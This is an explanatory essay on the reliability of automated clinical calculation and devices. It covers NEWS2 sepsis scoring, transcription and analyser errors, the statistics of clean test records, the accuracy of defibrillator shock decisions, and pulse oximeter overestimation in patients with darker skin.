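# Can an AI system be trusted to read medical instruments and apply a clinical formula in life-or-death decisions?

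## The steps from a measurement to a treatment decision

A clinical formula, also called a clinical calculator, is a published equation or scoring rule that converts a patient's measurements into a risk, a grade or a dose. Hospitals use these formulas to decide who needs antibiotics urgently, how much insulin to give and who joins a transplant list. Machines already do much of this work. A defibrillator analyses a heart rhythm to determine whether to give a shock, and an insulin pump sets a dose using readings from a glucose sensor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices goes back to 1995. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations on it by December 2025, including 331 from that year. Language models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots, can now attempt clinical calculations from a doctor's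 written notes.

The arithmetic is usually the easy part. A wrong treatment can start anywhere between the patient's finger and the drug.

### One patient, seven steps

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at an English emergency department with a suspected chest infection. The danger is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A nurse takes the usual observations and scores them with NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published as *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). Each observation is given up to 3 points, with more points for values further from normal.

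| Observation | Reading | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 115 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

NICE's *Suspected sepsis*, a flowchart from the body that writes treatment guidelines for the English health service, classifies a total score of 7 or more as high risk and calls for antibiotics within one hour. With a score of 6, the clinician may delay antibiotics for up to three hours while looking for a more specific diagnosis. The patient's oxygen reading passes through seven steps before that decision.

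1. Sensor. A clip on her finger, a pulse oximeter, estimates how much of the haemoglobin in her blood carries oxygen. The typical error is a reading a little above or below the true value. At 96% instead of 95% she loses her point for oxygen, and her total drops to 6.
2. Transmission or transcription. The number reaches the record over a network or by a nurse's hand, and the typical error is a wrong, late or missing entry.
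3. Choice of inputs. A person or a program picks the values that go into the formula (with language models, the field calls this parameter extraction). The typical error is a correct number from the wrong patient, in the wrong unit or from the wrong time. NEWS2 adds a trap of its own, a second oxygen scale for patients prone to retaining carbon dioxide. A saturation of 91% on air earns 3 points on the ordinary scale and none on the other.
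4. Formula. Software adds up the points. The typical error is an implementation error: the published rule is sound, but the program carries it out wrongly, say with one cut-off a digit out.
5. Decision threshold. The recommended action changes at a set value, here 7, and the typical error is a threshold that suited the patients in the original studies but not the ones in this hospital.
6. Recommendation. A message appears on a screen. The typical error is a message without the exception that matters; NICE wants clinicians to interpret the score in light of the patient's other illnesses, and a bare "6, moderate risk" includes none of that.
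7. Action. A nurse starts the antibiotic, or a pump delivers a dose. The typical error is a wrong or late dose, sometimes because a clinician went along with bad advice from a machine (automation bias).

In a closed loop, the machine measures, calculates and acts without a person approving each step, but clinicians are involved in this patient's care. If she scores 6, a clinician still reviews her and her blood lactate within the hour, and a lactate above 2 mmol/L moves her to high-risk treatment anyway. Staff recalculate the score every hour, and a worried clinician can raise her risk level at any point. A one-point error would therefore probably delay her treatment rather than kill her. However, NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* counts the hour for antibiotics from when the score is calculated, so a late entry delays everything after it.

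Transcription, one of the seven steps, has high error rates. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared paper charts with meter records from the Royal Melbourne Hospital in 2019, when glucose meters uploaded every result to a server but nurses still copied the results by hand. Of 4,391 readings, 13% were wrong on the chart and another 7.4% were missing. A little over half of the wrong ones were off by at least 0.4 mmol/L, which the researchers considered enough to matter clinically. The recorded time was off by more than five minutes for 36% of readings. The study did not trace whether any patient came to harm.

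Typing values into a computer does not prevent copying errors. In *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, Sowan and colleagues found mistakes in 2.2% of the values that intensive care staff copied to a paper log and in 8.1% of those in the electronic record. Most such errors cause no harm, but *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* recounts a case in which a transcription service changed 8 units of insulin to 80 and the patient died. Automatic upload removes the copying step, but the reading must still be assigned to the right patient, and *What We Should Consider in Point of Care Blood Glucose Test* cites a higher rate of identification errors for bedside tests than for central laboratory tests.

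### Three kinds of machine

People use the word "AI" for machines that fail in different ways. The simplest is a fixed algorithm inside a device, such as NEWS2 in a bedside monitor. Its designers wrote the rules, and the same inputs always produce the same output. With the ordinary oxygen scale, NEWS2 has only 12,000 possible combinations of scoring bands, so a test program can check every one against the published chart.

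A narrow trained model does one task, such as flagging sepsis from hospital records. Its developers fitted it to examples instead of writing out its rules, so nobody can check it against a chart. Testers have to run it on patients whose diagnoses they already know, and the results hold only for reasonably similar patients.

Unlike conventional software, a general-purpose language model takes open-ended requests in ordinary words and can give different responses to similar inputs, according to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A vision-language model also takes images. In an August 2026 news release, the FDA said devices built on generative AI may have risks that traditional software and other AI devices don't. It suggested testing them in two stages, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. The agency wants manufacturers to evaluate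 the finished device and not just the underlying model, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That seems right, since the instructions and software around a model can change its answers, and the model's supplier may update it later.

Products can combine these. UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, talks with patients about their insulin. The FDA's summary describes a treatment plan set by the clinician, a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". The law firm Steptoe reports that a locked, deterministic algorithm does the dosing while the language model handles the conversation. With this design, the language model could still misinterpret a glucose value, but it should not be able to make up a dosing rule.

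### Random and systematic error

An instrument's readings can have two kinds of error. Random error is the scatter among repeated readings of the same blood, and an instrument with little scatter has high precision. Systematic error, or bias, is the average amount by which the readings are above or below a reference measurement, the most accurate one available. Averaging several readings reduces random error but not bias.

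From 2024 on, English laboratories learned that a biased instrument can lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. HbA1c is a blood test for average sugar over the past weeks, and doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes from 48 mmol/mol upwards. The British device regulator, the MHRA, reported in *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025) that one make of analyser tended to read too high and that some patients had received a false diagnosis of diabetes or pre-diabetes. The BBC reported in *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* that 16 hospital trusts had these machines. The 55,000 patients need another test, but nobody has shown that most of them were misdiagnosed. One patient who was, Vicky Davies from Hull, took the maximum dose of metformin for four months and had stomach trouble and dizziness before her doctors told her to stop.

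An invented example shows why bias matters most for patients near a diagnostic threshold. Suppose the threshold is 48 mmol/mol, a patient's true value is 46, and an analyser's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1. Without bias, a single reading reaches 48 about 2 times in 100, and the average of four readings almost never does. If the analyser also reads 3 mmol/mol too high, a single reading reaches 48 in 84 cases out of 100 and the average of four in 98, so repeating the test makes the wrong diagnosis more likely. The same bias doesn't change the diagnosis for a patient whose true value is 35 or 60. The average error over all patients is therefore a poor measure of safety, which depends on how many patients are close enough to the threshold for an error to change their diagnosis.

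Even with a perfect instrument, a threshold will miss some patients who need action and flag some who don't. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that a system detects, and specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it correctly leaves alone. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. When a condition is rare, most alerts can be false even if both figures are high. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it detects 45 of them but also raises 95 false alarms, so about two in three alerts are wrong.

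Real systems can do much worse. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a narrow trained model in use at more than half of US hospitals. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

### How errors combine

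Six steps lie between the patient and the final action. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all six work about 94% of the time (0.99⁶), so at least one fails in about one case in 17.

Some steps are less than 99% accurate. *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method* gives transcription error rates of 0.83% to 5% in clinical laboratories. At 5%, the share of chains completed without an error falls to 90%. In Melbourne, only 80% of glucose values reached the chart correctly, which would lower that share to 76%. The share of patients who get the right treatment can be higher, because some errors have no effect. For example, copying a saturation of 94% as 95% doesn't change the NEWS2 score.

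The multiplication is valid only if failures are independent, and in hospitals they often are not. In the intensive care study, the 98 wrong entries in the paper log came from 30 of the 234 patients, perhaps partly because sicker patients have more tests. Shared causes produce bigger clusters of errors. A problem with calibrator, the material that laboratories use to set an analyser's scale, can shift thousands of results in the same direction on the same day. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, one of several trusts whose HbA1c results were slightly too high in the second half of 2024, blamed a problem with the manufacturer's supply of calibrator.

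Linked failures can barely lower the 94% figure, because six steps that each fail once in 100 times can't spoil more than 6% of chains. They do more damage to backup checks. Two independent checks that each miss 1 error in 100 will both miss only 1 in 10,000. If both depend on the same calibrator, they could both miss as many as 1 in 100, and the second check would then add nothing. A confirmatory blood test run on the same biased analyser has this problem.

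### What a clean test record can show

Manufacturers like to report that a system made no errors in testing. How much that is worth depends on the number of cases. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

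(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact answer, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,100 cases without a failure, both versions give an upper bound of 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. The true rate may well be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. If a hospital group used the system on 100,000 patients a year, about 270 failures a year would still be consistent with the test result. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 cases without a failure.

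Drug researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades and have learned its limits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves it for samples above 30 and recommends first checking how thorough the search for harm was, because unnoticed failures are also counted as zero. The rule works for subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but their smaller samples give looser bounds. If only 60 of the 1,100 patients were over 85, the bound for that age group is 5%. The cases also have to be independent, so 1,100 readings from 40 patients can't be counted as 1,100 cases.

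Sometimes a study cannot reasonably expect zero adverse events. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculates that no liver events in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such events were expected in that population anyway, so the study plan included a comparison group.

### Correct software, working software, useful software

Verification checks whether software was built to its specification, while validation checks whether it works on real patients in its real use. A system can pass verification and still fail validation, and the HbA1c analysers were close to a textbook case of this. While trusts were recalling patients, the manufacturer, Trinity Biotech, stated in a notice quoted by the trade magazine HSJ that the system "continues to operate within specification when operated per manufacturer's instructions". Those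 instructions gave the intended use as monitoring people who already had diabetes, but laboratories were also using the analysers for diagnosis. A small constant bias matters less in monitoring, because it cancels out when a doctor compares a patient's result with the previous one. It does not cancel out when a result is compared with the fixed diagnostic cut-off of 48. Trinity Biotech has since agreed to add diagnosis to the intended use.

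Public evidence of validation is patchy. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study. It also cites a finding that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled.

An accurate AI system does not necessarily make patients better off. An accurate sepsis alert does no good if the doctor has already ordered the antibiotics, or if nobody reads it. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for outcome evidence on 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation. They linked 34 to registered trials, and only 3 to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions. The search probably missed some trials, because it relied on links in the FDA's own summaries. Most of the devices are also radiology tools, which are far removed from treatment.

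To trust such a machine, people need to know how often it errs and in what ways it fails, and they need a way to catch failures in time. Authorisation and a clean test record are not enough on their own. The first reports of bias in the HbA1c analysers came in April 2024, but the problem was not caught in time for Vicky Davies, who got her diagnosis that October. For the woman with a NEWS2 score of 7, an error would have to be caught within an hour.

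## Defibrillators that decide whether to give a shock

A patient with suspected sepsis has about an hour and a clinician at her bedside, while someone who collapses in a railway station has minutes and perhaps a stranger with an automated external defibrillator (AED). The AED picks up the heart's electrical signal, the ECG, through two adhesive pads on the chest and determines whether to give a shock. *Automated external defibrillator* (Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of AEDs from 1979, so researchers have had decades to compare the machine's decisions with what the patients needed.

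Whether to give a shock depends on the heart's rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the main pumping chambers quiver chaotically and move no blood, and a shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm restart. Ventricular tachycardia (VT), a very fast beat that starts in the same chambers, sometimes needs a shock too. In asystole, the heart has almost no electrical activity and a shock doesn't help. The patient needs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is chest compressions and rescue breaths. A person who has only fainted has a normal rhythm, which a shock could disrupt.

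### From the pads to the decision

Philips (2019) describes its algorithm, SMART Analysis, in a note for users. It is a fixed algorithm with three parts.

The device first checks the pads by measuring the electrical impedance between them. High impedance suggests a loose pad or poor skin contact, and the device plays a voice prompt telling the rescuer to press the pads down.

Next the device checks for artifact, which is electrical noise from someone moving the patient, from compressions or from a pacemaker. Movement also changes the impedance, so the device compares the ECG with impedance and other signals from the pads. If they vary together and the noise is larger than the heart's own signal, the device stops the analysis and plays a voice prompt telling everyone to keep still. This is a form of abstention, and it causes little delay because people can usually fix the problem in seconds.

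The device then scores the ECG in segments of 4.5 seconds, using four features:

- Rate. A faster rhythm is more likely to need a shock. The minimum is about 135 beats per minute, and that applies only to the most disorganised rhythms.
- Conduction, which shows in the shape of each beat's main spike. A narrow, sharp spike means that the impulse is spreading normally and the patient may well have a pulse.
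- Stability, or how closely each wave resembles the one before. In VF they hardly do.
- Amplitude. A segment below 0.1 millivolts counts as asystole.

The heart rate required for a shock rises as the shape and stability of the beats approach normal. A regular ventricular tachycardia with very slow conduction has to reach about 165 beats per minute, while an infant's heart at 250 gets no shock if its beats are sharp and alike. The device starts charging after one shockable segment. If it finds two non-shockable segments first, it announces that no shock is needed. The process takes at most 20 seconds.

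The defibrillator keeps analyzing the heart rhythm after it has charged. Philips published a recording from a patient in asystole in which the artifact check missed fast chest compressions and the device gave the message "Shock advised". When the rescuer stopped compressions, the flat line appeared and the device disarmed itself.

Other makes use other cut-offs, so a patient whose signal is near a cut-off can get a different decision from a different device. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose upper heart chambers were fibrillating while the lower ones beat only now and then. During one analysis the lower chambers did not beat, and the small waves from the upper chambers measured between 0.08 and 0.2 millivolts. The device's threshold for asystole was 0.08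 millivolts, so it wrongly classified the waves as VF and gave a shock. Other AEDs have thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts, and one set at 0.2 would have classified the same signal as asystole.

### What the bystander controls

A semi-automatic AED analyses the heart rhythm and charges, and a person presses the button to deliver the shock. A fully automatic model gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself, which makes it a closed loop. With either type, the bystander places the pads, makes sure nobody touches the patient, and can switch the device off or remove it.

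The bystander can prevent a shock by not pressing the button, but can't deliver one that the algorithm has rejected. The button is a poor check on the diagnosis, since most bystanders can't interpret an ECG. It probably serves mainly to protect the people around the patient, because the person pressing it can see whether anyone is still touching him. Professional crews often carry defibrillators with a manual mode, in which trained staff interpret the rhythm themselves. Philips made its automatic mode more cautious than a clinician might be with borderline rhythms, because it expects people with only basic training to use it.

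### The 1997 performance criteria

In 1997 an American Heart Association (AHA) task force set separate targets for each type of rhythm that these algorithms assess, and international standards later adopted those targets. The last column gives the results that Philips reports from its own collection of recordings.

| Rhythm | Right decision | Target | Minimum recordings | Philips algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
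| Coarse VF (large waves) | shock | over 90% | 200 | 99% of 300 |
| Rapid VT | shock | over 75% | 50 | 78% of 100 |
| Normal rhythm | no shock | over 99% | 100 | 100% of 300 |
| Asystole | no shock | over 95% | 100 | 100% of 100 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | no shock | over 95% | 35 | 100% of 450 |

The first two targets are for sensitivity, and the other three, which are higher, are for specificity. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, by three FDA scientists (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010), attributes the 99% target to the danger of disrupting a normal rhythm. The target for VT is low because some patients with VT still have a pulse. When three cardiologists labelled more than 3,000 recordings for Philips, most of their disagreements were about whether to shock a particular case of VT.

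If the device misses a rhythm that needs a shock, it can also detect it on the next analysis, after about two minutes of CPR. However, *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the chance of survival falls by 3–4% for each minute in VF with continuous CPR and by 10–12% without it. One missed analysis would then reduce the chance of survival by something like 6–8% if the bystander keeps up good compressions, and by 20% or more if nobody does them.

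Philips notes that moving its cut-off to catch more of the missed VF and VT would also produce more shocks for rhythms that don't need one. It chose to be aggressive with VF and conservative with VT. The AHA set no target for fine VF, which has small waves, because the benefit of a shock is uncertain. The Philips algorithm advised a shock in 52 of the 97 fine VF recordings that the cardiologists considered shockable.

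The criteria are weaker than they look, partly because the test samples are small. By the rule of three, 100 normal rhythms without a wrongful shock are compatible with a true error rate as high as 3%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. The standard reflects this uncertainty by setting a lower confidence limit for each target, which a Philips manual lists as 97% for normal rhythm. The test recordings also contain none of the artifact that is common in real recordings.

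### Accuracy on real patients

In *Evaluation Of A Shock Advisory Algorithm In An Automated External Defibrillator*, Gao, Liu and colleagues checked the algorithm in the Philips FR3 defibrillator, using heart rhythms from 1,619 patients whom four US ambulance services treated with the device between 2015 and 2017. They used the first analysis from each patient and, if there were later ones, one of those chosen at random. Three experts labelled the rhythms without seeing the device's advice. The algorithm detected 312 of 324 shockable rhythms (96.3%) and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 2,205 non-shockable ones.

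A rescuer wants to know how likely the device's advice to shock is to be right. The device advised a shock 315 times and was right 312 times (99.0%), so it was wrong about once in 105. When it advised no shock, it was wrong 12 times in 2,214, or about once in 185. Both figures exclude borderline rhythms such as fine VF.

The 99% depends heavily on specificity, because non-shockable rhythms outnumbered shockable ones by nearly seven to one. If specificity had been 95%, the AHA's minimum for most rhythms, there would have been about 110 wrongful messages instead of 3, and more than a quarter of all "shock" messages would have been wrong. Krauthamer and colleagues give the general formula, where prevalence is the share of patients with a shockable rhythm:

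chance that "shock" is right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If people put AEDs on everyone who fainted, and only 1 in 100 had a shockable rhythm, about 88% of the FR3's "shock" decisions would be correct, given its sensitivity and specificity.

The DEFI 2022 study tested a different device, made by Schiller, with the first responders of the Paris Fire Brigade. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,144 decisions in 285 patients, with the rhythms labelled by three emergency physicians. Sensitivity for VF was 94.9%, and specificity was 99.3% or higher for each class of non-shockable rhythm. But the study enrolled only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at the first analysis, so the data exclude any VF it missed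 at that point. The study also included only 3 cases of rapid VT and 16 analyses of normal rhythm, against the AHA minimum of 100. Two of the authors work for Schiller, and one holds the patents on the algorithm.

Children's heart rhythms are harder to classify, partly because their hearts beat faster. Menant and colleagues, again with two Schiller employees among them, reviewed 1,600 recordings from 328 children and teenagers whom the same fire brigade treated between 2010 and 2018. The devices missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly classified 3 of 1,515 others as shockable. Some of the missed rhythms were just below the algorithm's threshold of 150 beats per minute for VT. Others were VF so fast, at over 500 per minute, that it resembled muscle noise. In all three false alarms, the algorithm counted every beat twice because a large second wave followed each one. The devices detected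 71 of 73 coarse VF rhythms.

The worst results come from *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators used by emergency medical services* (2015), a study from Antwerp. Two physicians independently reviewed 837 analyses from 135 consecutive patients, and a third settled their disagreements. The devices missed 23 of 148 shockable episodes. Seven of these misses were due to external artifact, seven to fine ventricular fibrillation, four to algorithm errors on a clean signal, and five to a combination of causes. The devices also classified 25 of 689 non-shockable episodes as shockable.

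*Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a 2017 Amsterdam study by Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, examined 3,310 analyses from 1,114 AED recordings. The counts below include mistakes that rescuers caused, for example by moving the patient.

| Study | Shockable rhythms missed | Others called shockable | "Shock" correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
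| Gao and colleagues | 12 of 324 (3.7%) | 3 of 2,205 (0.1%) | 312 of 315 (99%) |
| Didon and colleagues | 35 of 692 (5.1%) | 10 of 1,720 (0.6%) | 657 of 667 (99%) |
| Zijlstra and colleagues | 26 of 1,073 (2.4%) | 44 of 2,237 (2.0%) | 1,047 of 1,091 (96%) |
| Menant and colleagues (children) | 9 of 85 (10.6%) | 3 of 1,515 (0.2%) | 76 of 79 (96%) |
| *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators used by emergency medical services* | 23 of 148 (16%) | 25 of 689 (3.6%) | 125 of 150 (83%) |

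Some of the spread comes from what the researchers excluded. The study of children left out recordings with artifact, and Gao and colleagues left out rhythms that their experts could not identify. These exclusions can't explain all of the spread, because 13 of the 25 wrongful calls in Antwerp were algorithm errors without any external artifact. Such errors occurred in 1.9% of non-shockable episodes, more than ten times the rate in the FR3 data, so the devices probably differed in quality too.

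The Antwerp physicians judged the missed or delayed shock clinically relevant in six cases. Four of these patients survived with some neurological deficit, one died without regaining consciousness, and one never regained circulation. Fifteen of the wrongful calls led to a shock, and none of those patients' rhythms deteriorated. In Amsterdam, only 2 shocks after the 44 wrongful calls changed the rhythm.

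So missed shocks seem to have done more harm than wrongful ones, but I don't think the data are enough to show that the AHA got its priorities the wrong way round.

Nearly all of these patients were already in cardiac arrest, so they had little heart function left for a shock to disrupt. The 99% target is meant to protect people who still have a working heartbeat when a bystander attaches the pads, and these studies included very few of them.

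### Chest compressions and the signal

Rescuers push on the chest 100 to 120 times a minute. According to Lim and colleagues, this adds interference to the ECG at 1–3 cycles per second, with overtones above that, which overlaps with the features that distinguish one heart rhythm from another. A filter that removes the interference can therefore remove part of the heart's own signal. Conventional AEDs avoid the problem by prompting rescuers to pause for 8 to 20 seconds, during which the patient's blood stops moving.

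Current practice is two minutes of CPR between pauses to check the heart rhythm. Menant, Debaty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* that this suits few patients well. When VF returns after a shock, 82% of the time it returns within the first minute, and the patient then waits until the next pause for another shock. A patient in asystole, which is not treated with shocks, gains nothing from the pause.

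The Schiller device in DEFI 2022 analyses the rhythm while compressions continue. From one minute into CPR, it acts on the result of a 16-second analysis. If the result is "non-shockable", the rescuer continues CPR until the two-minute mark. If it is "shockable", the device prompts the rescuer to pause and checks again for five seconds on a clean signal before it advises a shock.

Didon and colleagues measured how much chest compressions reduced accuracy. Sensitivity for VF fell from 99.1% on clean signals to 92.9% during compressions. Specificity for asystole fell further, from 98.7% to 86.5%, because compressions add waves to what should be a flat line. An algorithm not designed to handle compressions would presumably do worse.

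The second check makes these errors tolerable. Of 1,465 analyses of non-shockable rhythms during compressions, only 3 ended in advice to shock. But compressions were paused unnecessarily 118 times, in 76 of 271 patients, for a median of 10 seconds. If the first step misses a patient's VF, the patient waits for the two-minute analysis, as with a conventional AED. The median time from the return of VF to the next shock fell from 117 seconds to 53.

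Stryker's cprINSIGHT algorithm has a third possible output, "pause needed", for signals it can't classify during compressions. It gave this output in about 30% of analyses. After the pause, its combined sensitivity for VF was 95.4%, compared with 91.4% for the Schiller device's two steps. However, the studies had different patients, and the Stryker study included only 110 cases of VF.

Other methods try to clean the signal. Older filters estimate the interference from a second measurement, such as compression depth, and subtract it, but most AEDs on the market lack the necessary sensors. Lim and colleagues, working with the manufacturer Defibtech, instead trained a neural network to reconstruct the clean ECG from the corrupted one, then passed it to an existing FDA-approved algorithm. The combined system had a sensitivity of 97.5% for VF and a specificity of 99.3% for normal rhythm, and it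 made no decision in 3.6% of cases.

Those figures come from artificially mixed signals. The researchers took 40 recordings of real compressions on patients in asystole, whose hearts add almost nothing to the signal, and combined them with clean ECGs from 464 other people, always at the same noise level. Only nine of the 464 were in asystole, the rhythm that compressions obscure most. The network has not yet run on a defibrillator's hardware, and in 2024 Didon and colleagues found no evidence that any AED used machine learning for this task.

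It is also unclear whether analysing heart rhythm during compressions saves lives. Menant, Debaty and colleagues cite better survival in DEFI 2022 only for people who collapsed in public and were connected to an AED quickly. They say that *Rhythm Analysis during Compressions*, a review by ILCOR, the international body behind resuscitation guidelines, makes a weak recommendation in favour of further trials.

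### Errors by algorithms, operators and hardware

The Amsterdam study separates device errors from other errors most clearly. Zijlstra and colleagues counted 129 errors in 3,310 analyses, and 93 of them (72%) came from the operator or the circumstances of use. Another 35, about 1% of analyses, were device-related: 15 wrongful "shock" messages and 20 wrongful "no shock" messages.

In the largest group of errors, 59 of 129, the algorithm advised a shock but nobody delivered it. The operator failed to give the shock 33 times and pressed the "off" button 8 times, and in 17 cases someone had removed the AED. Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic models could prevent most of these errors. Such models would prevent the 33 operator failures, which are over half of the undelivered shocks but only a quarter of all errors. They would also deliver some wrongful shocks that a hesitant bystander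 might withhold.

An older study from Boston found a similar pattern. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covers 3,448 rhythms from 1995 to 1997. There were 2 inappropriate shocks, and 130 shockable rhythms got no shock. The reviewers attributed 70 of the 130 to operators and 55 to the AED.

Most of those operators were trained. Members of the public do worse, at least in simulations. *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, reports that when participants were retested after three months, 64% of those aged 25 to 54 delivered a shock successfully, but only 26% of those aged 55 to 65 did. For a bystander in that older group, the algorithm's accuracy matters less than whether they can deliver the shock at all.

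There is much less evidence on hardware. An AED with a dead battery leaves no ECG to review, so studies of recordings can't include it. Interference from radio equipment is another risk. In *Radiated radiofrequency immunity testing of automated external defibrillators*, Umberger and Bassen (2011) tested AEDs for it with signals that pulsed one to three times a second, like a heartbeat, and concluded that the existing standards needed changes.

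Many algorithm errors leave a recording, but they are found only if someone reviews it. The Antwerp physicians recommended reviewing every AED intervention. Hulleman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that clinicians did not routinely retrieve the recordings and generally took an AED shock as a sign that the patient had been in VF. Under that assumption, the 47-year-old man who was wrongly shocked while the upper chambers of his heart were fibrillating would also have been misdiagnosed with VF.

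## Pulse oximeters that read too high in people with darker skin

A good defibrillator stops its analysis when it detects that chest compressions are distorting the ECG. A pulse oximeter has no comparable check for the effect of skin pigment, because a reading that is two points too high looks like any other. Nurses enter that reading into early-warning scores, and patients at home use it to decide whether to call for help.

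### From two colours of light to a percentage

The clip shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) through the fingertip, and a detector measures how much gets through. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin without it. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but the amount they absorb hardly changes from moment to moment. The arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the pulsing part of the signal should come from arterial blood alone.

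For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC/DC for red) ÷ (AC/DC for infrared)

R rises as the blood carries less oxygen. A calibration curve, usually a straight line or a quadratic, converts R into a saturation percentage. A textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R. If the pulse makes up 0.76% of the red signal and 1% of the infrared signal, R is 0.76 and the screen displays 91%. If R falls to 0.64, the screen displays 94%.

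Manufacturers fit the curve to data from healthy volunteers, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*. The reference measurement comes from arterial blood, which a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter analyses. The curve's accuracy for a patient therefore depends on how closely the patient's fingers match the volunteers'.

### Why pigment can shift the result

For a long time the usual view was that skin colour shouldn't matter. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024), a review of 44 studies, explains the reasoning. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs a constant share of the light, so if it halves the red light, it halves both the AC and the DC, and their ratio stays the same.

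That argument works if pigment only dims the light. But as Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025) point out in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, the method also assumes that light takes the same path through everyone's tissue and that red and infrared light scatter equally. They simulated light in six layers of skin, with 43 concentrations of melanin and 11 levels of oxygen saturation. At the same true saturation, more melanin meant a lower R, so a curve fitted to light skin gave readings that were too high. Their simulated probe measures light reflected from the skin, whereas a finger clip measures light that has passed through. The simulation supports the mechanism but can't predict the size of the error in a hospital device.

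The light source may also contribute. An LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood differs slightly from the light used for calibration. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of this band affected the size of the bias. That could be one reason some oximeter models do much worse than others.

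### The 2026 study of five NHS oximeters

During the pandemic, NHS England supplied fingertip oximeters to COVID patients at home. The guidance was to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of the models supplied. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, funded the study (BMJ Group, 2026).

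The participants were 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units who already had a tube in an artery for routine blood samples. Just before drawing a sample, staff put two of the five oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle and wrote them down. Between June 2022 and August 2024, this produced 5,656 blood samples and 11,018 pairs of measurements. None of the readings influenced treatment.

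This study measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies used ethnicity as a stand-in. The spectrophotometer gives a colour angle that is higher for lighter skin. The researchers deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain, and 150 of the 903 participants were in the darkest category. Their main comparison is between a typical patient with light skin (46°) and a typical patient with dark skin (−44°).

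At the same true saturation, all five oximeters read higher on dark skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. Whatever the patient's skin tone, they all read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. The higher readings on dark skin could therefore be closer to the truth when a patient was well oxygenated, but they made the overestimate worse when the patient was short of oxygen.

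The difference in missed cases was much larger. Patients with a true saturation of 92% or less should have gone to an emergency department, but a reading above 94% called for no action. Among these patients, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. For any one device, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high with dark skin.

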